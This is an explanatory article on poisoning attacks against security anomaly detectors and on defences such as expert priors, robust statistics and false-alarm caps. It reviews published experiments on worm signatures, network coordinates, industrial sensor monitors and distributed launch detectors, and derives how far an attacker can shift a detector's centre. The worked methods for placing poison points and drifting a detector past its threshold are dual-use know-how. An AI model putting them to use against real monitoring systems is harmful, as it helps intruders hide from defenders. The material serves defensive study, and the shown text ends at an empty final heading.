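# Expert priors and robust statistics as limits on attackers who poison security detectors

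## How a detector learns normal behaviour and how an attacker can change it

An anomaly detector is a program that learns a model of normal behaviour from past data and raises an alarm when an event lies too far from that model. Organisations use these detectors to monitor network traffic, e-mail and industrial plant. Earlier intrusion detection relied on rules that an expert wrote to describe normal and hostile behaviour. Those rules often missed new kinds of intrusion, which is why researchers turned to machine learning, according to Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*

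An attacker who can supply some of a detector's training data can poison it, which means choosing that data to change what the detector learns. Two kinds of defence limit the change. In the first, experts can set a prior (a belief about the model's parameters that precedes the training data) or forbid certain models outright. The second replaces ordinary averages with robust estimators, whose results change only by a limited amount when a minority of the data is arbitrary. Both defences make the detector perform worse on honest data, so defenders need to know how far an attacker with a given share of the data can move the detector, and how much performance they lose by limiting that movement.

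### A monitor of outbound traffic

Suppose a monitor watches the traffic leaving a company server. An intruder who steals data has to send it somewhere, so an unusual rise in outbound traffic should raise an alarm. Every minute the monitor records a few measured quantities, called features, such as the megabytes sent and the number of destinations. This example uses only megabytes sent, with invented numbers. In a week the monitor collects 10,080 values, and their mean, 100, is the centre of the model. The threshold is a distance of 40 from the centre, so a minute with 60 to 140 megabytes passes and any other minute raises an alarm. Low values matter too, since they may indicate a crashed service.

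With two features the accepted interval becomes a circle, with three a sphere, and with more a hypersphere. Barreno and colleagues analysed a detector of this type, which accepts points within a fixed radius of the mean of the training data. They chose it because it permits exact analysis and did not present it as the state of the art.

Displacement, D, is how far the attacker has moved the centre towards his target, divided by the radius. Suppose an intruder wants to copy out a database at 80 megabytes a minute. Added to the usual 100, this makes 180, well outside the accepted range. For 180 to pass, the centre must rise to 140, a displacement of D = 1.

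### Why the monitor needs retraining

A model trained only once becomes outdated as normal behaviour changes. As the company gains customers, legitimate traffic climbs to 130 megabytes a minute, and the monitor begins to raise false alarms on busy afternoons. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, observe that many security detectors need periodic retraining because the distribution of ordinary data shifts gradually. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, write that operators of industrial plants often retrain detectors on data from the running plant because the monitored signals drift. An attacker who imitates the signals of corrupted sensors during this retraining can teach the detector to miss the real attack later.

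This weakness has long been known. NIDES, an early intrusion detector, updated its profile of each user daily and gave older data progressively less weight. Slides from SRI, the research institute that built NIDES, list "slowly moving to a new norm" among the ways to defeat a statistical detector.

Anything the attacker causes the server to send enters the week's record, so he does not have to break into the monitor or touch its files. He may control one program on the server, or he may only be a customer who can request downloads. He can add data, but he cannot change the honest traffic or lower any recorded value. Huang and colleagues placed similar limits on the attacker in their study of a backbone network. He could add spurious traffic, up to the capacity of the links, but he could not delay or discard existing traffic or falsify the measurement reports.

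An attacker can do harm just by adding traffic. If he raises one minute in ten to 140 megabytes, the top of the accepted range, the next model has a mean of 104 instead of 100. The top of the range rises to 144, so the following week he can send slightly more without triggering an alarm. How far he can raise the limit by repeating this depends on his share of the data and on how quickly the monitor discards old minutes.

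The simple detector of Barreno and colleagues takes the natural precaution of leaving every minute that raised an alarm out of the training data. This stops the attacker from using one enormous value, but he can still use any value inside the edge, and the edge moves with the centre. The defender could also keep all past data forever, which slows the attacker greatly, but Huang and colleagues point out that the model then also adapts less and less to normal changes.

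### Poisoning and evasion

An attacker may use both poisoning and evasion, which Vassilev and colleagues distinguish by stage. Poisoning happens while the model is being trained, and in data poisoning the adversary inserts or modifies some training samples. Evasion happens after deployment, when the adversary modifies the samples that the model classifies. Papers from the 2000s call poisoning a "causative" attack and evasion an "exploratory" attack, a class that also includes probing a detector for information.

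An intruder can evade the server's detector without influencing its model by stealing slowly. If he sends 30 megabytes a minute, the total rises to about 130, which is under the threshold. Copying a database of 24,000 megabytes then takes more than thirteen hours. Poisoning the model would let him send 80 megabytes a minute and finish in five hours. A defence that keeps the model's centre from moving therefore prevents the faster theft but not the slower one.

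Data used for poisoning may be harmless in itself. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a spammer who plans to send the pitch "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" He first sends the same words in a different order: "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that counts single words cannot tell the two messages apart. Once it has retrained on the innocent message as good mail, the sales pitch is more likely to get through. For this reason, the 2006 paper uses "attack" only for an action against the learning system and "intrusion" for an action against the computers it protects. A poisoning attack can be complete weeks before the intrusion begins.

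### Hidden intrusions and false alarms

An attacker may want a detector to miss something (an integrity attack) or to raise so many false alarms that its owner switches it off (an availability attack). NIST currently defines an integrity violation as forcing a system to perform against its intended objectives and produce outputs that suit the attacker, and an availability breakdown as disrupting other people's timely and reliable access to the system's outputs or functions. For detectors, the 2010 paper links integrity to false negatives (missed intrusions) and availability to false positives (alarms about legitimate events).

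Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. The 2006 paper counts both types of error under availability if there are enough of them to make the system useless. Vassilev and colleagues classify the attack on industrial detectors as an availability attack, although it results in a missed attack. Asking what the attacker gains is safer than relying on the label.

An attacker can do serious harm by causing false alarms, because detectors judge so many events. The monitor judges 1,440 minutes a day. If one normal minute in a thousand raises an alarm, an administrator has one or two to check each day. If one in ten does, he has 144 and will soon stop checking. In their work on a spam filter, Barreno and colleagues regarded a false positive rate of 10% as enough to make the filter unusable. They also noted that a user who turns the filter off will then see the spammer's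 advertisements, so an attack that causes false alarms can have the same result as one that evades detection.

The two effects can also occur together. If the attacker at the server moves the centre to 140, the accepted range runs from 100 to 180. Minutes with only honest traffic scatter around 100, so roughly half of them now fall below the lower edge and raise alarms. These alarms would expose an attacker who wanted to hide, but a monitor that reacts only to high traffic would not raise them.

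### What a threat model has to fix

Whether a detector is secure depends on the attacker. A threat model describes the attacker's goals and abilities. For poisoning, it must specify four things, and changing any one of them can make a sound defence useless.

The attacker's share, ε, is the fraction of the training data that he controls. The 2010 paper remarks that if he controls all of it, it is hard to see how a learner could learn anything useful, and most research assumes that he controls some but not all of it. The 2006 paper reports an early result by Kearns and Li that a learner that must keep its rate of classification errors below e can in general tolerate only a share of maliciously chosen data smaller than e/(1 + e). For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. The theorem concerns classifiers that learn from labelled examples, so it does not apply directly to the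 monitor, but 1% of the monitor's week is only about 100 minutes.

The values an attacker can send matter as much as how many he sends. Suppose the server has a one-gigabit-per-second link, which can carry 7,500 megabytes a minute, and the monitor trains on everything it records. An attacker who fills the link for 55 minutes in a week, about half a percent of the data, raises the mean by 40 megabytes, which is the full radius. If the monitor discards every minute above 140 megabytes before training, he would have to raise all 10,080 minutes of the week to that limit to move the mean as far.

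Huang and colleagues distinguish two models of an attacker's power over training data. In the insertion model, the attacker adds a limited number of data points with any values he likes, as a spammer does with messages. In the alteration model, he can change any or all of the points, but only to a limited degree. The insertion model fits a monitor that checks each connection separately, while the alteration model fits one that checks totals per minute, because other users contribute to every total.

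Attackers are also classified by how much they know. NIST uses "white-box" for an attacker who knows everything about the system, including its training data, "black-box" for one who knows little or nothing, and "gray-box" for the range in between. Huang and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They find it more reasonable to assume that some of the data stays private than that the algorithm stays secret. They also warn that assuming an all-knowing attacker can make an analysis too pessimistic.

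Finally, the attacker's goal matters, including how specific it is. An intruder who needs to copy one particular database at a particular speed must shift the detector's model of normal behaviour by a specific amount in a specific direction. If any undetected intrusion will do, he can shift the model in whichever direction is easiest.

### Two defences and their price

Barreno and colleagues proposed in 2006 to constrain the learner through regularization, a penalty in training that pulls a model towards simpler or expected parameter values. Ordinary training picks the model f with the smallest total error on the data. Regularized training picks the f that minimises

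Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ J(f)

where ℓ measures the error on each training example, J(f) is the penalty and λ sets its weight. They expected two benefits. The penalty smooths the model and removes complexity that an attacker might exploit. It can also encode a prior, and so bring in what an expert knows: a reasonable guess at the mean, for instance, or correlations from a related set of data. The more the learner has from such sources, the less it depends on fitting the data exactly, and the less influence the attacker has.

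For the server, an administrator who knows the business might put normal traffic at 100 megabytes a minute. Training then looks for the centre c that minimises

Σ (xᵢ − c)² + λ(c − 100)²

At λ = 0 the centre is the plain mean of the data. As λ grows, the centre stays closer to 100 whatever the attacker sends. λ can be read as a number of extra observations, the prior strength κ. As λ grows without limit, the data no longer affects the centre, and the company is again using an expert's fixed rule.

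According to the 2006 paper, a learner with more prior information is less able to adapt to the data, while one that relies more on the data is more vulnerable to attack. If a new product raises honest traffic to 150 megabytes a minute, the centre should move up too. A strong prior limits that move just as it would if an attacker had sent the traffic, because the formula does not distinguish between the two cases.

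The 2010 paper recommends using robust statistics to harden the learning procedure itself. It favours procedures with a high breakdown point (the smallest share of bad data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far) and a bounded influence function, which describes how the effect of one added data point on an estimate varies with that point's value. For example, one minute at 7,500 megabytes moves the median no further than one minute at 150 would, because only the order of the values matters.

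This protection also makes the detector slower to adapt to honest changes. Suppose honest traffic jumps from 100 to 150 for the last three days of the week. The mean rises to about 121, and the accepted range rises with it. The median stays among the old values until the new level fills more than half of the record, so more honest minutes raise alarms in the meantime. Huang and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which a learning method that makes weaker assumptions about its data withstands violations of those assumptions better, but may use the data less efficiently.

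The 2006 paper proposed these defences without testing them. It called its section on defences "speculative work" and left their efficacy to future research, and its one mathematical analysis concerns the attack. Four years later the same group still described its work on defences as tentative, although by then it had tested one of them experimentally, a method for screening training data. Vassilev and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many mitigations in the field remain empirical, meaning that they are used because they appear to work and have not been proven secure.

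## Detectors that failed because their training data was trusted

The designers of most of the systems described here knew that some of their training data would be bad, but they expected errors and noise. An attacker's data differs from noise because he chooses it after studying how the system learns. All of the failures come from researchers' experiments, since well-documented cases of a real intruder poisoning a working detector are very rare.

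### Worm signatures learned from the worm's own copies

An internet worm is a program that copies itself from one vulnerable computer to the next. A network filter can stop it with a signature, a set of byte strings that occur in the worm's traffic. Worms spread faster than analysts can write signatures by hand, so researchers built systems that learn signatures from traffic. One of these, Polygraph, compares a pool of suspicious traffic with a pool of innocuous traffic. In its simplest form, it keeps every byte string that occurs in all the suspicious samples and blocks any message that contains all of them.

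Polygraph was designed to handle worms that rewrite themselves with every copy. Even such a worm must contain certain fixed bytes to take over the vulnerable program, so the strings common to all copies should be the essential ones. This reasoning fails if the worm's author deliberately adds other strings to every copy, as Newsome, who had worked on Polygraph, showed with Karp and Song in *Paragraph* (2006).

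In one of their attacks, the worm's author draws up a list of α meaningless byte strings, and each copy of the worm includes each string with probability p. Once the learner has collected s samples, about αpˢ of the meaningless strings happen to occur in all of them and enter the signature. The filter blocks a new copy only if it contains every one of these strings. The expected share of copies that pass is

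F = 1 − p^(αpˢ)

and the attacker does best with p = e^(−1/s). Take 400 strings and p = 0.995. The formula gives a signature that misses 85% of the worm's copies after ten samples, 52% after 200 and about 1% after 1,000. The learner does get there in the end, but the worm spreads in the meantime. Under assumptions that favoured the defender, Polygraph could stop an ordinary self-rewriting worm when it had infected 0.5% of the vulnerable machines. With attacks of this kind the worm reached 33%.

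Every sample in the previous attack was a real worm with the correct label, so checking the labels would not have helped. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006) attacked the labels instead in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*. Signature generators typically get their suspicious traffic from an intrusion detector or a honeynet (a group of decoy computers), and both make mistakes. The learning algorithms tolerate some harmless traffic that gets into the suspicious pool by accident. But an attacker can craft harmless messages that the detector or honeynet will mistake for worm traffic, preventing the signature generator Polygraph from producing an accurate signature.

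Newsome and colleagues point out a remedy for this second attack. A monitor on the server can track whether a message really takes control of a program, which keeps harmless traffic out of the suspicious pool. However, the monitor slows the server considerably and does not help against a worm that carries meaningless strings. The delay in learning is also not unique to Polygraph. Slides for a 2008 conference talk, *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation*, report lower bounds on how quickly any algorithm that extracts patterns this way can reach a correct signature against an adversary.

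### Lies small enough to pass a filter

File-sharing programs benefit from knowing which computers are close to each other. A network coordinate system, such as the one used by the BitTorrent client Azureus (later Vuze), gives each computer a position in an imaginary space. The distance between two positions predicts the delay between the two computers, even if they have never been in contact. The positions depend on what the computers report about themselves, and some may lie. Two research groups showed that crude lies could disrupt several well-known systems, then proposed filtering the reports with outlier detection.

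The filter works only if hostile reports look unusual. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack*, Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues (2012) defeated it with false reports that were close enough to the truth for the filter to accept. As an invented example, suppose a filter rejects any report that differs by more than 10 milliseconds from the position it predicts. A malicious computer shifts its reported position by 5 milliseconds at a time. The filter accepts each report and updates its prediction to match, so after forty reports the position is wrong by 200 milliseconds. Chan-Tin and colleagues found this attack more disruptive than the cruder ones the filters were built to stop. They concluded that outlier detection alone cannot secure these systems.

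The outbound traffic monitor in the previous section has the same weakness, because its accepted range changes based on the values it has already accepted.

### False sensor readings in industrial plant

Neural networks that monitor industrial plants seemed at first to resist gradual poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) studied the autoencoder, a network that compresses a stretch of sensor readings into fewer numbers and then reconstructs the readings from them. After training on normal data, it reconstructs normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the residual, the gap between the real and reconstructed readings, exceeds a threshold.

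The attacker controls one sensor and knows the detector's model completely. He might make the sensor report a low water level when the tank is full, so that the pumps keep running until the tank overflows. The plant's controller and the detector both receive the false reading. The detector retrains periodically, but only on new data that raised no alarm, which its designers assume is safe.

Kravchik and Shabtai wrote two algorithms to exploit this. The simpler one tries a signal halfway between the normal readings and the planned false ones. If the signal raises an alarm, the algorithm takes a shorter step; if not, the detector retrains on the signal and the algorithm continues from there. The other algorithm, back-gradient optimization, runs the training steps in reverse to calculate how a change in the poison would alter the trained network's error on the planned attack.

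They tested both on recordings from SWaT, a scaled-down water treatment plant in Singapore. None of ten recorded sensor attacks could get past the detector at full strength. Four passed in milder versions, but adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and a lower threshold caught the fourth. They concluded that such detectors withstand poisoning better than image classifiers or malware detectors.

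Two years later the same pair, with Luca Demetrio and Battista Biggio, reported nearly the opposite in *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik et al., 2022). They kept seven of the SWaT attacks, all on water-level sensors, and tried each against detectors that modelled 2, 10, 20 or 30 time steps together. The simple algorithm succeeded in 25 of the 28 combinations. Two attacks on the first tank's level sensor had failed in 2020, even in mild form, against a model of four related sensors. In 2022 they needed only one or two poisoning samples to succeed against a model of the same four sensors with a window of two time steps.

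In the second study, the experimenters mainly changed how they built the attacks. The SWaT recordings contain the falsified readings but not the true water levels at those moments, which a real attacker would know, so they applied the same distortions to normal training data. They also changed the data scaling and the training routine, so the comparison does not isolate one cause. The later result still deserves more weight, because the experimenters gave the attacker information a real one would have, and the attack also worked on data from two other water systems and on a simulated chemical plant.

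The simulated plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, was a harder target because its controllers respond to false readings, so the poison disturbs the process and may shut the plant down before the attacker is ready. Kravchik and colleagues had to train two more models, one to predict how the plant would respond and one to predict a shutdown. Using these models, all four planned attacks succeeded after 4 to 11 poisoning samples. In three attacks, alerts fell to zero from 276, 73 and 133. In the fourth, they fell from 349 to 71, and the remaining alerts came immediately before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

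These attacks are difficult in other ways. On artificial signals, the attacker often needed several times as much poison as there was clean training data. The attacker also needed to know the type of network. Poison calculated for an autoencoder failed to hide the attack from a convolutional network in all 70 configurations, although it reduced that network's residual by a comparable amount. The calculations were too slow to run in real time.

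Kravchik and colleagues then tested several defences. Modelling longer stretches of data generally forced the attacker to supply more poison, but on SWaT, lengthening the window from 1 to 40 time steps lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms, from 0.846 to 0.824. Lowering the alarm threshold also helped, and on SWaT they could reduce it from the 0.2 they had mostly used to 0.05 without causing false alarms. Two detectors with different windows were harder to poison together than either was alone. For one artificial attack, the simple algorithm needed 8 poison samples for the first detector, 5 for the second and 62 for the pair. The clean training set was only as long as ten such samples.

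All of these measures make poisoning slower. Given unlimited time, the poisoning algorithms could teach the network to accept any attack except those ruled out by its last layer, which can only produce values between −1 and 1. Normal data lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The designers fixed the layer's limit in advance, and poisoning could not change it.

### One computer among hundreds

The security company F-Secure (now WithSecure) studied a detector that many computers train together. It looks for programs that start other programs in unusual combinations. Microsoft Word often starts other programs, and other programs often start the Windows command prompt, but Word hardly ever starts the command prompt, and when it does an attacker may have sent the user a malicious document. Each computer counts its launches and sends the counts to a central server, which adds them up. Apart from small constants,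 the score of a parent program a and a child program b is

score(a, b) = P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))

where P(a, b) is the share of all launches in which a starts b, P(a) the share in which a starts anything, and P(b) the share in which anything starts b. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose the server has counted a million launches, Word started 10,000 of them, and the command prompt was the program started in 20,000. By chance alone, Word would be expected to start the command prompt 200 times. If it did so once, the pair's score is 1/200, or 0.005. An attacker who controls one computer then reports 199 more such launches, which raises the score to 0.97. These reports add only 0.02% to the data, but they account for 199 of the 200 recorded launches of this pair.

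In *How to attack distributed machine learning via online training*, Kirichenko, Karpuk and Marchal (2020) tested a poisoning attack on real records from 247 computers, which had reported about 22.5 million launches in a day. The server accepted the counts without checking them and did not limit how much one machine could contribute. Large counts were not unusual, since one machine's legitimate count was 5.6 million, a quarter of the total. The attacker knew the previous day's model but not what the other computers would report next. He reached his target in about half of the cases when he added the number of launches he had calculated from the old model, and in all of them when he added 20% more.

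A less direct attack left the target pair alone and flooded the model with other rare pairs. Because the detector sets its alarm thresholds by percentiles, this makes rare launches in general look more ordinary. Kirichenko and colleagues used 9,047 false launches, about 0.04% of the day's total, to move one pair from category 50 to 30 on a scale from 1 (ordinary) to 90 (most suspicious). Moving another pair from 40 to 10 took 345,466 false launches, or 1.5%. They considered the smaller change hard to distinguish from the model's natural drift, but the larger one should have been visible to anyone monitoring the thresholds. Another attack used negative counts, which the server could have rejected.

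Marchal, Roshan and Kirichenko (2020), in *Responsible Development of Smart Information Systems*, then tested defences with reports from 3,149 computers and a finer scale of ten categories. The first defences replaced the sum with a more robust statistic. When one poisoned computer inflated the count of a target pair, using the median kept all five target pairs in category 5. With the sum, four had fallen to category 1 and the fifth to category 2. A trimmed mean that discarded the largest half of the counts did about as well. Trimming only a tenth was useless, because so few computers reported a given pair that there was nothing to trim.

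A median is supposed to hold as long as most of the data is honest. The server takes it only over the computers that reported a given pair, so having 3,148 honest computers out of 3,149 did not protect these pairs, each of which only one to five computers had reported. Patel (2021), in *A study of defences against poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment*, reports that five cooperating attackers defeated the median for four of the five pairs, and that ten, or 0.3% of all the computers, defeated it for all five. In the flood of unrelated rare pairs, even a single attacker succeeded, because his was the only report for most of those pairs.

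The median also made the detector worse when nobody was attacking it. It moved some highly suspicious pairs from category 6 to category 1, which is what a poisoner wants. Of the robust methods, scaling each computer's counts so that all computers contributed equally did the least damage, shifting a pair by 0.75 categories on average, but it also gave the least protection. Patel judges that these methods degrade the model too much to be worth using in practice.

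The team had more success with a second anomaly detector, which checked reports before the server added them up. They described each report by 18 numbers, such as the share of its launches in each suspicious category, and fitted an ellipse around the values for normal reports. The server discarded any report outside the ellipse. This method caught all 1,000 poisoned reports for each target pair and shifted categories by only 0.14 on average. When the attacker spread the poison over 50 machines, the method missed at most one report. An older method, AUROR, which sorts reports into two clusters and treats the smaller one as suspect, missed more than half of the poisoned reports in some of these distributed attacks.

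In a three-month trial with no known poisoning, the ellipse rejected 20 to 80 of the more than 40,000 reports each day. The team examined 20 computers whose reports the ellipse had repeatedly rejected and found mostly servers and machines with rare or newly installed software. Two were undergoing penetration tests, in which hired testers simulate an intrusion.

These results are good, but the attackers in the tests did not tailor their reports to stay inside the ellipse. The frog-boiling attack succeeded by staying within what an outlier filter would accept. F-Secure's filter was harder to shift because it ran for the three months without retraining, but an attacker who knew its limits could still try to stay within them.

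### How much of the data the attackers controlled

This evidence does not establish how often intruders poison detectors. In 2020, Kirichenko and colleagues knew of almost no widely reported incidents and found that organisations were not very worried. About six months later, Patel wrote that, as far as the team knew, practical attacks on real machine-learning systems were still almost non-existent. Such statements are weak evidence of safety, because successful poisoning can look like ordinary drift. Researchers had also paid little attention to poisoning. Of the seven earlier attack studies that Kravchik and colleagues compared with their own, six concerned evasion and only one concerned poisoning.

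In all four cases, the designers relied on a check of each individual item of data, which the attacker could pass with items that caused harm in combination. The worm samples had correct labels, the false coordinates and sensor readings raised no alarm, and the launch counts had a valid format.

The cases also show that the attacker's share of the data, ε, is of little use when calculated over the whole data set. The worm's author wrote every true worm sample, but the learner could still recover because the exploit required certain bytes. In the industrial experiments, the poison could outweigh the clean data because the attacker could add it over many rounds of retraining. At F-Secure, 0.04% of the launches was enough to shift the thresholds, and a few computers could outweigh the honest ones in the data on a rare pair. A defender who wants to use a limit on ε has to calculate it for the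 part of the data that determines the judgement under attack, and over the whole period in which that data affects the model.

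## How far an attacker can move a continuously updated average

When a detector's centre is a plain average, we can calculate how far an attacker can move it. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, credit the first analysis to Nelson in 2005 and to Nelson and Joseph in 2006. That analysis arose from the design of virus and intrusion detectors and concerned a detector that never discards old data. Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, extended it to detectors that do discard old data and to attackers who supply only part of the new data. They argue that experiments alone cannot establish security, because security depends on what an attacker could do, not on what happens on average.

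### The best poison point

The detector starts with n honest points and uses their mean as its first centre, c₀. It accepts any point within a fixed radius r of the current centre. Only accepted points move the centre, and each does so immediately. The attacker can only add points. Kloft and Laskov assume that he always knows the centre's location, since anyone watching the same server's traffic can compute roughly the same average.

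He wants the detector to accept a target A that lies outside the region. His displacement after i points is

D = (cᵢ − c₀) · a / r

where a is a vector of length 1 that points from c₀ towards A. The product counts only movement in that direction, so sideways movement earns him nothing. If the target lies 1.18 radii from c₀, he needs D = 0.18, because the centre only has to move as far as the gap between the edge of the region and the target.

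An accepted point x moves the centre by (x − c)/m, where m is the number of points that the average represents. The attacker therefore wants x to lie as far as possible in the direction of A. The farthest point that the detector still accepts is on the edge, at

x = c + r·a

The detector rejects anything beyond this point, and a point short of it or to one side moves the average less in the attacker's chosen direction. Each poison point placed here adds 1/m to D. It also moves the edge outwards by the same distance, so the next poison point can lie slightly farther out.

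### An attacker who supplies all the new data

Suppose first that every new point comes from the attacker. This can happen in practice, as in the frog-boiling example, where the malicious computer was the only source of reports about its own position.

If the detector never forgets, each new point has less weight than the one before. The first adds 1/(n + 1) to D, the second 1/(n + 2), and so on, which gives

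D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to move the average a distance D, so the number of points required grows exponentially with D. The detector also becomes slower to follow legitimate changes in the data.

A detector with a fixed window keeps the weight of each new point at 1/n. The simplest way to do this is the "average-out" rule, under which the detector removes one point's worth of the current average whenever it adds a new point:

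c ← c + (x − c)/n

It has to store only the centre, and old points fade gradually, much as they did in the user profiles of NIDES. Every poison point now adds exactly 1/n, so

D = i/n

and the attacker's effort grows only in proportion to the distance.

Unlimited memory has a larger advantage over a fixed window when the target is farther away. With n = 1,000, an attacker needs about 19,086 points to reach D = 3 against unlimited memory and 3,000 against a fixed window. To reach D = 0.18, the attacker needs 198 and 180 points, respectively. The logarithmic curve is almost straight for small displacements, so unlimited memory gives little protection against an intrusion that already looks nearly normal.

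Other ways of discarding data do not make the fixed window secure. If the detector removes a random point each time, the expected displacement is again i/n. Removing the oldest point is slightly worse for the defender at first, because the attacker pushes out honest points while his own remain. If the honest points that leave average c₀, the displacement is D = (1 + 1/n)ⁱ − 1 during the first n steps. Once the attacker has replaced the whole window, D is about 1.72, compared with 1 under the average-out rule.

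Kloft and Laskov expected better protection from a rule that discards the stored point nearest to the new one, because successive poison points near the edge should mostly replace one another. Under this rule, the attacker gains the distance between each new point and the point it replaces, so he looks for the widest gap between stored points. In simulations with 100 starting points and 500 poison points, D still grew linearly. The attack was slow with two features, but with 100 features it was faster than against the average-out rule, because points lie far apart in a space with many dimensions. Kloft and Laskov roughly estimate that the gain per step is proportional to n^(−1/d) for n stored points and d features. With 100 stored points, this factor is 0.1 for two features and 0.95 for 100 features.

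### Honest data as a counterweight

Most detectors continue to receive honest data during an attack. Let a share ε of the arriving points come from the attacker and the rest from honest users, whose mean stays at c₀. Under the average-out rule, an attacker's point moves the centre forward by 1/n radii. An honest point moves it back by D/n on average, because the honest mean lies D radii behind the centre. The expected change for each arriving point is therefore

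(ε − (1 − ε)D) / n

The forward push is constant, while the backward pull grows with D. They cancel when

D = ε/(1 − ε)

Starting from zero, the expected displacement approaches this ceiling but never exceeds it, however long the attack lasts. The attack fails in expectation if the target requires a larger D.

The fraction ε/(1 − ε) is the number of attack points per honest point. To move the centre by 0.18 radii, the attacker has to send 18 points for every 100 honest ones, or 15.3% of all points. Moving it a full radius takes as many attack points as honest ones. An expert's prior would reduce the maximum shift by adding a second permanent pull towards the starting value.

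The window length affects how quickly the attacker approaches the ceiling, but not the ceiling itself. With n = 1,000 and ε = 5%, the ceiling is 0.053. The centre moves half that distance after about 730 points, counting both honest and hostile ones, and 95% of it after about 3,150. A detector with unlimited memory has the same ceiling but takes longer to approach it.

The same limit holds for the monitor of outbound traffic, which retrains once a week. The attacker who raised one minute in ten to the top of the accepted range moved its centre to 104 megabytes in the first week. If he does the same in the second week, the centre moves only to 104.4, and if he continues every week, it approaches 104.44. To move the centre to the 140 megabytes his theft requires, he would need to control half of all minutes.

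However, the ceiling applies to the expected displacement, and the centre also moves by chance. Kloft and Laskov prove that the variance shrinks as the window grows. For n = 1,000 and ε = 5%, their long-run bound on the standard deviation is about 0.024 radii, almost half of the ceiling. An attacker needs the detector to accept his target only once, so a defender with a short window should leave a margin for this variation. Kloft and Laskov's simulation of this case followed the predicted curve closely, but it used a window of 100,000 points, for which the bound is only 0.0024 radii.

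### A cap on false alarms

The calculation above also assumes that the detector accepts every honest point, which stops being true as the centre moves. With its centre at 140, for example, the monitor would reject the lower half of the honest minutes, the ones that would have pulled the centre back most. Rejecting them increases the attacker's share of the accepted data and makes the next step easier.

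Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that if the detector rejects more than a share α of honest points, the defender assumes an attack is under way and restores the original centre. In a preprint with the same title, Kloft and Laskov (2010) also pause updating after such a reset.

While the false alarm rate stays below the cap, the attacker gains in two ways. Up to a share α of the honest points no longer pull the centre back. The honest points that remain also have a mean slightly closer to the target than c₀, because the missing ones lie mostly on the far side. This second effect moves the average honest contribution forward by at most α radii. With both effects included, the expected change per arriving point is at most

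(ε + α(1 − ε) − (1 − ε)(1 − α)D) / n

and the ceiling becomes

D ≤ (ε + α(1 − ε)) / ((1 − ε)(1 − α))

Setting α = 0 gives the earlier result. For an attacker with 5% of the data, a false-alarm cap of 0.5% raises the ceiling from 0.053 to 0.058. A cap of 10% raises it to 0.17, so a defender who tolerates many false alarms gives up most of the protection.

Kloft and Laskov warn that a very low cap would leave updating switched off almost permanently. An attacker could also trigger resets to keep the model out of date, and the detector would then raise false alarms as honest behaviour changed.

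The defender also has to know which alarms are false, because the rule depends on the false alarm rate among honest points. A rejection alone doesn't show whether the point was honest. Kloft and Laskov suggest caching new data, for example for 24 hours, until there is enough to estimate the rate before training on it. Even then, someone has to check the alarms or measure the rate on a set of trusted data.

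### Tests on web traffic

Kloft and Laskov tested these results on requests to web servers. They recorded ten days of traffic at a Fraunhofer research institute and drew 2,950 requests from it at random. They used 69 attack instances from 20 exploits in Metasploit, a toolkit for penetration testing. They adjusted the attack requests to match the normal ones in incidental details such as the server's address.

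The detector described each request by the three-byte sequences it contains. Nearly 17 million sequences are possible, but about 250 combinations of them accounted for 99% of the variation in the data. Without poisoning, the detector worked well on unseen exploits, scoring 0.987 out of a possible 1 on a measure of accuracy at low false alarm rates.

Creating the poison was harder than the geometry suggests, because a point in this space may not correspond to any real request. Kloft and Laskov built approximate poison points by joining pieces of legitimate requests. An attacker could hide the joined pieces in the body of a request type that doesn't need one, because the server ignores that body. These requests can be very long, which might attract attention.

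In the first experiment the attacker supplied all the new data, and the detector discarded the nearest stored point each time. The detector started with 250 legitimate requests and a radius that rejected 0.1% of them. All 20 exploits eventually passed, but the attacker first had to replace between 2% and 35% of the starting points, or roughly 5 to 88 requests. The attack progressed at about half the rate predicted for the average-out rule. Kloft and Laskov attribute the gap to the approximations in the poison.

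They then calculated the share of traffic each exploit would require if honest requests kept arriving. The exploits lay only 0.058 to 0.179 radii beyond the edge of the accepted region. Applying D/(1 + D) to these distances gives critical shares of 5.5% to 15.2%. Fifteen of the 20 exploits fall between 13% and 15.2%, and the other five are below 10%. The accompanying text gives a range of 5 to 20%, but no exploit in the table needs more than 15.2%.

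With distances this short, unlimited memory would have made little difference here. The distances are probably short partly because the detector scales every request to the same length, so even a very unusual request cannot lie extremely far from the centre.

Kloft and Laskov checked two of the critical shares that the formula predicts by simulating the attack against the average-out rule. The hardest target was an exploit for WebDAV, a file-sharing extension of Microsoft's web server, with a predicted critical share of 0.152. The attack failed at a share of 0.14 and succeeded at 0.16. The easiest target was an exploit for the administration program ALT-N WebAdmin, with a predicted critical share of 0.055. The attack on it failed at 0.045 and succeeded at 0.06.

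These matches are close and cover both ends of the range, but they test the ceiling better than they test the cap on false alarms. Kloft and Laskov chose the cap by measuring how the false alarm rate rose during poisoning on 500 honest requests they had set aside. They settled on 0.5%, which is only two or three of those requests, and they report no case in which a reset stopped an attack.

A critical share of 5% or 15% gives more protection on a busy server than on a quiet one. For the WebDAV exploit, an attacker needs about 180 requests for every 1,000 honest ones. On a site with ten million honest requests a day, that is 1.8 million a day, which would take substantial resources and be easy to notice. On an internal server with 1,000 honest requests a day, it is about 180, which a single laptop could send.

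### When the ceiling does not hold

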